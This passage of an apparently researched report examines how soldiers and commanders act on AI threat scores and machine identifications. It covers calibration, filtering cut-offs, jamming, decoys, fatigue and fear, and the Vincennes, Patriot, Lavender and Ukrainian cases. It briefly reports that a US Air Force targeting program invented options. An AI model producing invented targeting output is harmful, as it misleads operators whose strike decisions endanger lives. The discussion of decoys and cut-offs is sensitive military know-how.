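A warning that the machine can make mistakes doesn't seem to be enough to make people sceptical. Holbrook's participants followed the robot even though it told them it could be wrong. The Australian trainees were also warned, and they ignored the labels, but they could see some of the labelling mistakes on the screen. Holbrook's participants never learned which answers were right, so the warning was their only evidence that the robot was fallible. A soldier on a trail is in much the same position, because he may never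 find out who the last group of strangers were.

The largest difference is between Kahn's cadets and Holbrook's participants, and the timing of the advice can't explain it, since both groups answered before they received any. Timing does affect what an experiment can detect. When people answer first, researchers can count exactly how often advice changes an answer. But people may want to stay consistent with their first answer, and Kahn's cadets were reminded of theirs on screen just before they gave the final one. A label that is on the screen from the beginning can influence what people think they see, and researchers can detect this only by comparing labelled clips with unlabelled ones. In a third arrangement, the Israeli participants started from the machine's case for a strike.

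### Verdicts and scores

None of these studies is known to have tested a threat-likelihood score. Kahn's participants read advice that an aircraft was friendly or enemy, along with a sentence about how much the adviser had been tested. The Australian trainees saw labels without confidence values, and Holbrook's robot gave a verdict of enemy or ally. The Israeli study copied a real targeting system, but neither its abstract nor Shereshevsky's account mentions a percentage for how likely a target was to be hostile.

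A verdict, unlike a score, hides how strong the evidence is. Suppose a soldier is 60 percent sure that the three men are farmers, based on things the machine didn't use. If the score was calibrated where half of all groups are hostile, a score of 59 percent is 1.44 times as likely for a hostile group as for a harmless one, and it should raise his estimate that the men are hostile from 40 to 49 percent. A score of 95 percent should raise it to 93 percent. If the software reported both scores as "hostile", he would have no reason to treat them differently, and people who can't check a verdict tend to accept it.

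A number might also be easier to ignore. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend showing the software's confidence in future experiments, to learn how trust in the software works. Kahn's cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, which suggests that officers like them would also consider a percentage. The civilians did not clearly distinguish the well-tested adviser from the other one, and might not have paid attention to a percentage either.

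The soldier's task is more like Holbrook's than like identifying aircraft. He can check the video for a rifle, as the cadets checked the wings, but he can't see whether the men are hostile. The tablet also vibrates and shows the 59 percent score before he has seen the men, so he has no initial judgment of his own to stick to.

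## What do stress, deception and broken communications do to the soldier and the score?

Conditions that make the score less reliable often also make it harder for the soldier to notice that it is less reliable. In most experiments so far, people sat indoors with a working screen, and nobody was trying to fool the software. On a real trail, smoke may hide the three men, they may be in disguise, and the score may reach a tired soldier several minutes late.

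### Smoke, dust and distance

In the infrared drone pictures that Zhang and Su used, a typical pedestrian was 19 pixels high. If he was 1.75 metres tall, each pixel covered about nine centimetres, much more than the width of a rifle barrel. From three times as far away, he would be about six pixels high, and the picture would show little difference between a rifle and a hoe.

Smoke and dust also remove detail, although a thermal camera can see through some of what blocks an ordinary one. As the picture gets worse, a well-calibrated score should move towards the base rate in its training data. If half of the groups in that data were hostile, an image with no useful detail should score 50 percent, even in a valley where only 5 percent of groups are hostile. A soldier could easily take that for a serious warning. Real software may not even return the base rate on such unfamiliar images.

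The soldier would normally check the score against the video, but smoke hides the men from both him and the AI. Soldiers in Gardony's study misjudged more figures at 75 metres than at 50, and may have relied more on the score for the distant ones. The radio link works through smoke, but a ridge can block it, so the drone may lose contact if it flies behind one to get a clearer view.

### Camouflage and decoys

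An enemy can choose which evidence to spoil, whereas smoke hides everyone on the trail equally. In the earlier example of a second look, the software had a hit rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, and an all-clear lowered the score from 59 percent to 14 percent. Suppose fighters start hiding their rifles under long coats, which lowers the hit rate to 45 percent. An all-clear then has a likelihood ratio of 0.55 / 0.9, or 0.61, and should lower the score only to 47 percent. The tablet would still show 14 percent until someone discovered the trick and corrected the software.

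ExecutiveGov reports that the US Army trains its AiTR models on pictures from a range of environments to spot hidden or camouflaged targets in degraded conditions. It gives no hit rates for such targets.

Decoys are harmless objects made to look like targets. A Breaking Defense interview with Douglas Matty, then director of the Army's Artificial Intelligence Task Force, describes the common defence of comparing several sensors. If radar, infrared and a camera all indicate a tank in the same place, it is much more likely to be real than an inflatable copy or a fake radar signal. This works less well if the enemy puts a heater and a metal reflector inside the inflatable tank. Software that treated the three sensors as independent would then give the decoy a very high score.

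Camouflage also affects the soldier's own judgement. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, tested 79 US soldiers on a virtual-reality shooting task much like Gardony's. When the camouflage changed from unmixed patterns to a blend of 65 percent one side's and 35 percent the other's, the average share of friends they shot rose from about 12 percent to 28 percent, and the share of enemies rose from 73 percent to 79 percent.

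A soldier's "enemy" verdict is therefore weaker evidence when the camouflage is unclear, with its likelihood ratio falling from about 6.3 to 2.8. If the verdict were independent of the score, it would raise a probability of 59 percent to 90 percent when the camouflage is clear, but only to 80 percent when it is unclear. Deception can weaken the human check as well as the machine's estimate, and in this experiment it mainly endangered friends.

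### Jamming and delay

An enemy can block or fake the signals between the drone and the tablet, and a weak signal can delay them. A delayed score describes the men as they were when the drone filmed them, but they have been walking since then. At five kilometres an hour, starting one kilometre away, the delay has these effects:

| Age of the score | Distance the men have walked | Time left if the platoon has halted | Time left if it is walking towards them | Area the men could have reached |
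|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 m | 12 minutes | 6 minutes | – |
| 1 minute | 83 m | 11 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.02 km² |
| 3 minutes | 250 m | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 0.20 km² |
| 5 minutes | 417 m | 7 minutes | 1 minute | 0.55 km² |

The last column assumes that the men the drone filmed can leave the trail in any direction without slowing down. On a market morning with four other groups per square kilometre, the area they could reach in five minutes would contain about two of them. If the soldier then sees three men, they may be a different group from the one the drone filmed. Suppose the chance of that is one in three, and 5 percent of groups in the valley are hostile. The chance that these men are hostile is then two thirds of 59 percent plus one third of 5 percent, or 41 percent.

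How quickly a score goes out of date also depends on what it measures. Men who belonged to an armed group five minutes ago almost certainly still do, but their intentions may have changed, perhaps because they heard the drone.

Warning the soldier about a delay may not be enough, since it didn't help Bryant and Smith's players. It would be better if the tablet moved the men's mark forward and drew a growing circle around it to show the uncertainty.

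If the link fails completely, the soldier may mistake a lack of alerts for safety. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups, only 0.6 percent of the groups the detector didn't flag were hostile. If jamming blocked 30 percent of its messages at random and the screen didn't show the loss, 2 percent of the groups without an alert would be hostile. Showing the time since the last contact would remove this ambiguity.

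Losing the link can itself be a warning. If the link fails four times as often when fighters with a jammer are nearby as when they aren't, a failure multiplies the odds that such fighters are nearby by four. The three men might still be farmers. If the hills often block the signal, the multiplier will be much closer to 1.

### Showing only the confident alerts

A system can cope with a weak communications link by sending less data. Matty's task force tried this at Project Convergence 2020, an Army experiment at Yuma Proving Ground. He told Breaking Defense that showing the right information "at the appropriate level of confidence" had sped up the mission. Users did not have to sort through many false detections, and the system did not have to send all its video. He also said that having a person in the loop was "not a huge time sink". He gave no figures for the time saved or for how many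 real targets the filter had hidden.

Any filter that hides groups scoring below a cut-off will hide some real threats. Suppose the software detects 200 groups in a day and gives 150 of them a score of 4 percent, 40 a score of 30 percent and 10 a score of 80 percent. If the scores are calibrated, these sets contain 6, 12 and 8 hostile groups. A cut-off of 60 percent produces ten alerts, eight of them true, but hides 18 of the 26 hostile groups. A cut-off of 20 percent produces 50 alerts, 20 of them true, and hides six hostile groups.

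The stricter cut-off would probably look better in an exercise that measured only speed, because soldiers would spend no time on enemies they weren't alerted to. It would also have filtered out the three men, who scored 59. For a soldier who should check anything above 5 percent more closely, the 20 percent cut-off is better, provided he has time for 50 alerts a day.

Breaking Defense adds that the software should consider how surprising a report is. Information theory measures surprise in bits as −log₂ q, where q is the probability of the report beforehand. A report with a probability of one half carries 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 carries about 10. The article's example is a possible enemy commando team just over the hill from headquarters, which deserves attention even if the evidence is ambiguous. But that report is important mostly because of the harm the team could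 do, since a soldier can safely ignore a harmless sight that may be just as surprising, such as a goat on a roof.

Sending alerts without the video also leaves the soldier with no evidence to check. A single still frame might provide enough evidence and would use much less bandwidth than video.

### Tired soldiers

In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) found hints that exhausted people may not simply defer to a machine. They tested 22 US Army drone operators in a flight simulator in the evening, most of them after a duty day of more than 12 hours. For an hour, the operators searched a crowded area for a wanted person while also confirming or denying a target aid's alerts about enemy armoured vehicles. The aid was 90 percent accurate for half of the operators and 70 percent accurate for the rest.

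Two full questionnaires showed no clear difference in trust between operators with the better aid and those with the poorer one. A single question did show that operators with the better aid were more inclined to believe it over themselves when they were uncertain. In a further analysis, the difference in trust between the groups grew with fatigue, from 0.4 points among the least tired operators to 1.4 among the moderately tired and 5.0 among the most tired. The most tired trusted the better aid more and the poorer aid less than the others did.

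If this is right, fatigue made people more sensitive to how good the machine was. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier work with similar results, and suggest that tired people stop putting effort into monitoring a machine that doesn't reduce their workload. That could be sensible with a poor aid, but a tired soldier might also give up on a good one after it makes a few early mistakes.

The evidence is very thin, however. The analysis split 22 people into six groups, so each had fewer than four on average. Operators rated their own fatigue after the mission, and struggling with a bad aid may have tired some of them. The researchers recorded how operators used the aid but published results only on what operators said about it.

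The evidence is stronger that mental fatigue affects the decision to shoot. In *Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017), 20 US infantrymen fired live ammunition on two days. On one day they first spent 49 minutes pressing a button whenever a digit other than 3 appeared on a screen, and on the other they first watched a documentary about trains. Targets then popped up for 0.6 seconds, each with white lines that showed whether to shoot it. Four in five were meant to be shot.

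The soldiers' rate of wrongful shots was 32 percent after the documentary and 48 percent after the tiring task. Their aim was as good as before, and they missed hardly any more chances to shoot. Head and colleagues think the soldiers got into a rhythm of shooting and couldn't stop the movement in time, even if they saw that they should. The button task required the same kind of restraint, which probably made the effect larger than it would be after, say, a long march.

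The soldier on the trail has minutes to decide about a strike, so his mistakes are less likely to be reflexive. The result is more relevant if the men walk round a bend and surprise the platoon. Commanders who test only marksmanship would not notice the problem, because a tired soldier can still hit what he shoots at.

### Fear

The soldiers in Cantelon's study did a shooting task twice. In one session they got an electric shock after every mistake, and in the other only a vibration. The threat of a shock raised their heart rates from 83 to 90 beats a minute during the shooting. It did not significantly change how well they distinguished friend from enemy or how ready they were to shoot. But they shot enemies slightly sooner, when the figures were about 5 percent farther away, and their confidence in their decisions fell from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5.

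These results don't show that fear is harmless. The shocks barely raised the anxiety that soldiers reported, and they were partly predictable because they followed mistakes. A platoon that expects an ambush is surely under much greater stress. Cantelon and colleagues also note that earlier shock experiments had found more shooting at friends.

More realistic training scenarios suggest that fear narrows what people notice. In *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, participants in close-combat training underestimated details of the exercise afterwards, especially if their cortisol, a stress hormone, had risen. Those who underestimated more were more likely to have fired on an unarmed person in a separate test. These are correlations, so the stress need not have caused the shots. But if fear does make a soldier miss details, he loses the local cues he was supposed to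 add to the score, such as the empty terraces.

*A Reasonable Officer* put police through a highly realistic scenario in which, after the officer had shot a suspect, a bystander quickly pulled out a phone while saying aloud that he was filming. One officer in five shot the bystander, including some who had already wrongly shot the suspect while he was only threatening to harm himself. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking studies, finds that officers who decide correctly direct their attention well. In one study, elite officers who correctly shot armed suspects increased the share of their gaze on the object in the suspect's hand from 18 to 71 percent. A soldier can't watch someone's hands while looking down at a tablet, so once the men are close, he should watch their hands and not the score.

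### Time pressure

Studies of civilians suggest that people in a hurry rely more on machine advice. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) measured how far people moved towards an AI's estimates in a pathology task, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). The average rose from 0.49 without time pressure to 0.55 with it, while participants' confidence hardly changed. Relying more on the AI would be an improvement if its estimates were better than their own.

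*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) found that time pressure made people rely on the AI's advice more but less appropriately, and their accuracy fell. People who stood to lose money took 40 percent longer over their first decision, but their overall accuracy also fell. Simply giving a soldier more to lose is therefore unlikely to make him use the score well, even if he thinks for longer.

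When people see the advice also matters. In an online experiment, *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared showing people the AI's advice at the start with showing it after they had made their own judgement. People who saw it at the start were quicker but followed more of the AI's mistakes, with or without time pressure. The soldier's tablet also shows the score at the start. Asking for his own judgement first would take a few seconds. The case for doing so is strong when the men are a kilometre away and he has several minutes, but it would be a bad idea at 50 metres.

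Halting the platoon would also reduce the pressure, because it doubles the time before the men arrive.

### What the exercises have measured

A 2020 experiment at Fort Carson, Colorado, used a failing vehicle and a real gun, which laboratory studies can't reproduce. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) reports on four two-person crews, each of which controlled an armed robotic vehicle from inside another vehicle during live-fire gunnery.

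Each of the four crews faced seven engagements worth up to 100 points each, with 70 needed to qualify. Together they qualified in 23 of the 28. Three crews totaled 689, 685 and 600 points. (The paper prints 684 for the best crew, but that crew's individual scores and the paper's average imply 689.) The fourth and least experienced crew scored 299 because it was slow to identify and engage targets.

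Crews could score well without trusting their machines. On a scale from 0 to 100, the soldiers driving the robots gave their cameras and other awareness systems an average of 26 for trust, and their gunners gave them 51. The drivers rated the robots' trustworthiness 1.6 out of 7. Many chose to do things by hand, partly because of technical faults and limits on how fast the robots could drive themselves.

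Distrust of machines this slow and faulty isn't necessarily algorithm aversion. But distrust may also have spread without direct experience, since the gunners gave the robots' self-driving a low rating although they had never used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have influenced them. The study had no crews without robots for comparison, so the gunnery scores can't show whether the robots helped.

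Later exercises have been much larger, but the public results are mostly about speed. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* describes Project Convergence-Capstone 6 in July 2026, where British, Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and US forces tested more than 90 technologies, including electronic warfare equipment. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, an Army press release about one of the exercises, says its planning software could cut work from days or hours to seconds, but gives no measurements. At the African Lion exercise, an officer told CBS News that a decision that might have taken two or three hours five years ago had taken three minutes. The soldier on the trail needs that speed because he can't use an answer that takes two hours. But the officer's comparison doesn't show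 whether the fast decisions were as good as the slow ones.

The US Air Force has published some figures on quality, but for planning missions, not identifying people. Its *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the DASH 3 experiment in Las Vegas in September 2025, the best software produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were viable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) points out that Air Force training doesn't usually cover such a complex scenario. The figures also compare the best of several programs with typical human performance, which favours the machines.

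According to the Department of Defense, the software in the previous experiment, DASH 2, was only about as accurate as people, but it gave recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that the software also made things up. The extra options are less useful if somebody has to find the invented ones among them.

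The Army has set a measurable but poor goal. Dagens' *US Army says it is "drowning in data", forcing shift to AI* reports that developers of a system tested at the Dynamic Front exercise in Europe want it to agree with human analysts in as many as 90 to 95 percent of cases. If analysts judged 5 percent of groups hostile, a program that called every group harmless would agree with them 95 percent of the time. Agreement would also rise if hurried analysts simply accepted more of the machine's answers.

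### Does AI lift the fog of war?

Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands the Army unit behind that test, argues that it does. Armies now have so many sensors, he says, that nobody can process everything they collect. Software can connect shipping movements, power cuts and supply deliveries across thousands of reports to reveal preparations for war that analysts would need months to piece together. On the trail, the drone gives the platoon several minutes' warning of three men it might otherwise have met at a bend. That warning reduces the platoon's uncertainty even if the 59 percent is badly calibrated.

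Sceptics reply that people made similar promises about earlier technology. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) observes that as armed forces relied more on information systems, they had more coordination problems and more frustration in long conflicts. That is a good reason to doubt predictions of effortless control, but it doesn't show that the systems made things worse, because those conflicts might have gone worse without them. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) argues that unmanned weapons will not make war more precise or controllable, because human passions will make such wars easier to start and harder to end. This could be true of a whole war even if each patrol saw its own trail more clearly.

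*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports a warning from a September 2026 hearing in Washington that people may no longer be able to check what the machines produce. Pickler expects a war in Europe to require processing more than 1,500 targets a day, which he considers beyond human capacity. At three minutes each, checking 1,500 targets takes 75 hours of work, or about ten analysts on eight-hour shifts. At two hours each, it takes 375 analysts. People could therefore keep up if a glance at the screen counted as a check, but they would need a much larger staff to investigate every target properly.

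With the tablet, the soldier learns earlier that there are men on the trail, but he also has to wonder how old the score is, whether the link is working and what the filter has hidden. Designers can remove much of this new uncertainty by showing the time of the last picture, the state of the link and the cut-off for alerts. The old uncertainty about whose side the men are on is harder to remove, and it is the one an enemy has most reason to preserve.

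## What do real wars show about people acting on machine identifications?

The best wartime records come from air defence, where investigators could sometimes compare what a crew believed with what the equipment had measured. In two well-documented cases, crews made opposite mistakes. The crew of an American cruiser in 1988 did not use the best data they had, while the crew of an American missile battery in 2003 accepted an incorrect machine identification.

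### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot the plane down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, reconstructs those minutes from the recordings of the ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and weapons.

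Aegis tracked the aircraft and read the code from its transponder. The recordings differ sharply from what the crew reported or remembered:

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III, which any aircraft can use | Also Mode II 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude in the last minute | Rising from about 11,000 to 13,000 feet | Falling, to 7,000 or 8,000 feet |
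| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots |
| Position | 3.4 nautical miles from the centre of an airway 20 miles wide | Off the line that airliners usually followed |

The military code probably came from another aircraft. The sailor in charge of identification had a separate indicator that kept reading transponders at a set distance even when the selected aircraft moved. He selected the Airbus at take-off and left the indicator reading signals from around the airport for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code, and the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

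He announced an F-14, and another crew member then labeled the aircraft "F-14" on the large screen in front of the captain. Anyone who looked at the screen could have taken the sailor's mistake for the machine's identification.

The false altitude came from a petty officer who kept announcing that the aircraft was descending. The large screen couldn't show altitude. The captain's air warfare adviser had the correct altitude on his console, but he passed on the petty officer's reports without checking it. He said of the men who had made such reports, "I had no reason to doubt them."

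Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort new information to fit that expectation. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have misread his display, or called out distances that others mistook for altitudes.

A simpler explanation for the false speed is that someone on the Vincennes may have looked up the Airbus's first track number, 4474. That number later belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away that was flying at 448 knots, and one operator briefly called it up. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up on the data link between ships, but someone on board could still have used the old number.

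### Did the crew overrule a correct identification?

Aegis never identified the aircraft as an airliner, although in a common version of this story it did and the crew overrode it. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. It correctly showed a climbing aircraft with a Mode III code, and an operator labelled that aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy". The code couldn't establish that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft used all the codes and sometimes followed airline routes.

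The crew didn't weigh a machine's advice and reject it, so their mistake was not algorithm aversion. The adviser never looked at the figure that contradicted him. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, citing leaks, that the inquiry blamed the operators, but the inquiry's recommendations also covered the equipment. Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on the large screen and to find a way to make the transponder indicator follow the selected aircraft.

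Several of the sixteen reasons the inquiry lists for the captain's decision would have been true of almost any airliner that morning. The aircraft was heading straight for the ship, but the ship was only about a mile from the centre of the airway. Warnings of an attack over the 4 July weekend applied to every aircraft in the area. Other reasons, such as the weapons an F-14 could carry, mattered only if the aircraft was an F-14, so they weren't evidence that it was one.

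The aircraft's silence was weak evidence too. The crew sent several of their warnings on a military frequency, and some were addressed to an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". An airline pilot who heard those words would have had no reason to think they were meant for him. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency. If an airliner is nearly as likely as an attacker to stay silent, silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

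Altitude could have been much more informative to the captain. Suppose, as in the soldier's case, that the chance of a hostile aircraft was 59 percent, that a climb was four times as likely for an airliner as for an attacker, and that a descent was four times as likely for an attacker as for an airliner. The correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have lowered the chance to 26 percent, while the false report that it was descending would have raised it to 85 percent.

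Even a correct "F-14" label would not have shown that the aircraft was attacking. American ships had challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times in the month before, and the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February, so most of the aircraft they challenged were evidently not attacking. But Iranian fighters had threatened American ships during a battle in April, and another battle was now under way.

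The officers who reviewed the case disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. Fogarty thought the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe thought neither the F-14 label nor the altitude probably decided the matter, because the captain would still have faced an unidentified aircraft that he had to assume was hostile.

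Crowe's argument implies a very low threshold for firing. If a captain considers missing an attacker four times as bad as shooting down an airliner, the formula for p* gives a threshold of 20 percent. A 26 percent chance would still exceed it, so correcting the altitude might not have changed the captain's decision.

The crew of the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was the closest thing to a comparison group. Some of them thought the same aircraft was carrying pilgrims to Mecca. Their captain decided it was no threat to his ship because of its course, its lack of radar emissions, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, and past experience. So the available evidence could lead to the right answer, but the Sides was not in the gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying straight at it.

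### Patriot and the allied jets

Patriot is an American air defence system whose software classifies what its radar detects. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its main task was to stop ballistic missiles. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

On 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile heading directly for the battery. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an identification signal, got no answer and fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were far too broad. Programmers had based the criteria on the many anti-radiation missiles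 worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq, and the Tornado's descent met them.

The software had already used the missing reply to the encrypted identification signal to assign the missile symbol. According to the Ministry of Defence, a reply would have prevented the classification. A crew could easily have treated the symbol and the missing reply as two separate signs of danger. That would have counted the missing reply twice, like the soldier who raises his score because of clothes that the software already included in its calculation.

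The missing reply was misleading in any case, because the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew relied on a radio relay through another battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

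*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the transponder and found that the crew had followed procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but it also counted those rules, the software and the crew's training as contributory factors. A working transponder would have saved the aircraft. Tighter criteria or a few seconds' delay might also have saved it, since the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

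In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Army psychologist Hawley (2007) attributes the crews' behaviour to automation bias, by which he means any unwarranted reliance on a machine. The Tornado case is a poor example of automation bias in the narrower sense, because this crew had little evidence that the machine was wrong. Hawley's criticism of the organisation is stronger. He reports that earlier tests had revealed Patriot's classification problems, but that neither the software updates nor the operators' training fully fixed them.

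### An order that fired a missile

The second friendly jet was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot died. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how it happened. After the loss of the Tornado, units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that commanders could check a target before firing. Electromagnetic interference then created a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at the track at once. One did, and with no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on the F/A-18.

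The second look was a sensible precaution, but it worked only if everyone remembered which mode the system was in. The officer either didn't know or forgot under pressure. An Army board wanted to reprimand him for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley calls the board's view hindsight bias and doubts that the crew knew they were shooting at an aircraft.

Hawley's own 2007 report and a 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, say instead that the system classified the jet itself as a ballistic missile. That would be a recognition error, whereas with a false track the software classified something that did not exist. The later account is more detailed, but outsiders can't check it against the Army's classified inquiry.

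American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements during the campaign. Nine were against ballistic missiles, and two brought down friendly jets. If the nine count as correct identifications, a decision to fire had a predictive value of 82 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the system led to a wrongful shot only about once in 20,500 flights. Real missiles were so rare that even this low error rate made nearly one engagement in five a mistake, and halving the rate would still have made about one in ten a mistake.

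Even 82 percent overstates the reliability of the symbol seen by the crew that shot down the Tornado. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, and the one shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit a friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore learn little about the reliability of the anti-radiation missile symbol from the system's success against ballistic missiles.

### Lavender in Gaza

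*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. They also said that a check before a strike could take about 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

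The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The military and the officers disagree about what the software did and how carefully people checked its results. The officers' account is specific, but outsiders can't determine which account is right without the scores or the records of the checks.

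The officers also said that the army approved the system after a sample of several hundred of its choices proved about 90 percent accurate. If that is right, about one in ten of the people marked was a mistake, and checking a target's sex would have caught few of these mistakes. If three quarters of the people marked by mistake were men, for example, every 1,000 people marked would include 900 militants, 75 men who were not militants, and 25 women. Removing the women would raise the predictive value only from 90 to 92 percent.

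The cut-off probably mattered more than the 20 seconds. One officer said that the number of targets depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a militant, and that lowering it added police and civil defence workers. Suppose 10,000 people score above 80, of whom 95 percent are militants, and another 10,000 score between 60 and 80, of whom 59 percent are. Lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 doubles the list and reduces its overall accuracy to 77 percent, but the identifications it adds are as uncertain as those of the soldier's three men. An accuracy check made at the old cut-off would miss this because it would not include the added people.

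In the Israeli experiment described earlier, military personnel preferred a human officer's word to a machine's output, while Abraham's sources describe approving a machine's selections almost automatically. Both accounts could be true, because participants in an experiment have no list of thousands to get through and no superiors asking for more targets.

### Targeting software in Ukraine

Ukrainian units use programs such as Delta and Kropyva to share enemy positions and choose targets. They also use onboard software that can help a drone navigate, recognise an object or follow a target through the last part of its flight. A 2026 commentary in The Jerusalem Post says such drone capabilities are already emerging in Ukraine and Israel, and that people still set the mission, the rules and the confidence threshold at which the machine acts. The commentary gives no error rates for these systems.

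Following a target is much easier than deciding whether it is hostile. If an operator marks a vehicle and the software keeps the drone on it after jamming cuts the radio link, a person has already made the identification, though the software can still lose the vehicle or switch to another one. If the software also chooses the vehicle, a confidence setting has to replace the operator's judgement. Confidence that the vehicle is a truck doesn't show who is driving it.

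*The Algorithmic Fog of War* (Rondeaux, 2026) describes an artillery commander with minutes to choose between different targets recommended by Delta and Kropyva, neither of which explains its recommendation. The scene is hypothetical, but it illustrates a real risk. Rondeaux gives a figure of over 600,000 enemy location reports a month, or about 14 a minute, which is too many for anyone to check one by one.

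Two programs that use the same reports can identify the same targets but rank them differently. One may rank a gun first because it is dangerous, and the other a truck because it is about to leave. The commander has to know what each ranking is for. Matching rankings would be weak confirmation, because one false report could distort both.

Rondeaux gives a firmer example of what happens when the link fails. Before Russia's offensive near Kharkiv in May 2024, Ukraine's 92nd Assault Brigade reported that its Starlink satellite connection had become intermittent. The brigade couldn't share intelligence quickly and fell back on text messages. A commander in that position may not know whether a recommendation is missing because there is no target, the software has failed or the enemy is jamming the connection.

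### What carries over to a patrol

The Jerusalem Post distinguishes between AI at headquarters, which helps commanders make sense of large amounts of information, and AI at the front, which may have to act within seconds. The soldier with the tablet is somewhere in between, because he is close to the danger but has several minutes and still makes the decision himself. A headquarters that checks each target for 20 seconds has usually chosen that pace. It could hire more analysts, shorten the list or follow up a random sample of its targets. The soldier's time is limited by the three men walking towards him, so he can't wait a week for more intelligence.

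A badly chosen cut-off at headquarters can also put thousands of people on a list before anyone notices, whereas an error of judgement on a patrol endangers only the people on one trail. If the soldier's tablet receives labels from headquarters, some may be wrong for this reason, so he should know whether each label came from the drone, an analyst or another soldier. The large screen on the Vincennes did not show who had entered the label "F-14".

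The F/A-18 case is relevant to the tablet's "coordinate a strike" button because a soldier might press it to get a drone ready while he keeps checking whether the men are hostile, and a distant operator might take the request as confirmation that they are. Separate commands for "prepare" and "strike" would help only if the soldier and the operator saw the same status on their screens.

The Vincennes couldn't hide from an aircraft closing at five or six miles a minute, and a real anti-radiation missile could have destroyed the Patriot radar within about a minute. The platoon has time to take cover or move off the trail because the three men are a kilometre away, so its threshold for a strike should be higher than in either of those cases.

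Identifying people is also a different problem from identifying aircraft. Sensors can measure the differences between a fighter jet and an airliner, although the crew still had to judge intent. In a drone's video, a combatant may look identical to a farmer. Patriot's record with ballistic missiles is therefore no evidence that a machine could do as well at recognising a hostile group on a trail.

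### Why wars provide weak evidence

Much of the record is secret or missing. The Defense Science Board published a short summary of its Patriot review but kept the full report classified. The board also warned that investigators often had too little data to determine the exact causes. The published Vincennes inquiry has many deletions, including most of the rules of engagement. Its investigators didn't have the Airbus's flight recorder, and they couldn't recover from the ship's Aegis system what the captain and his two main advisers had done at their consoles.

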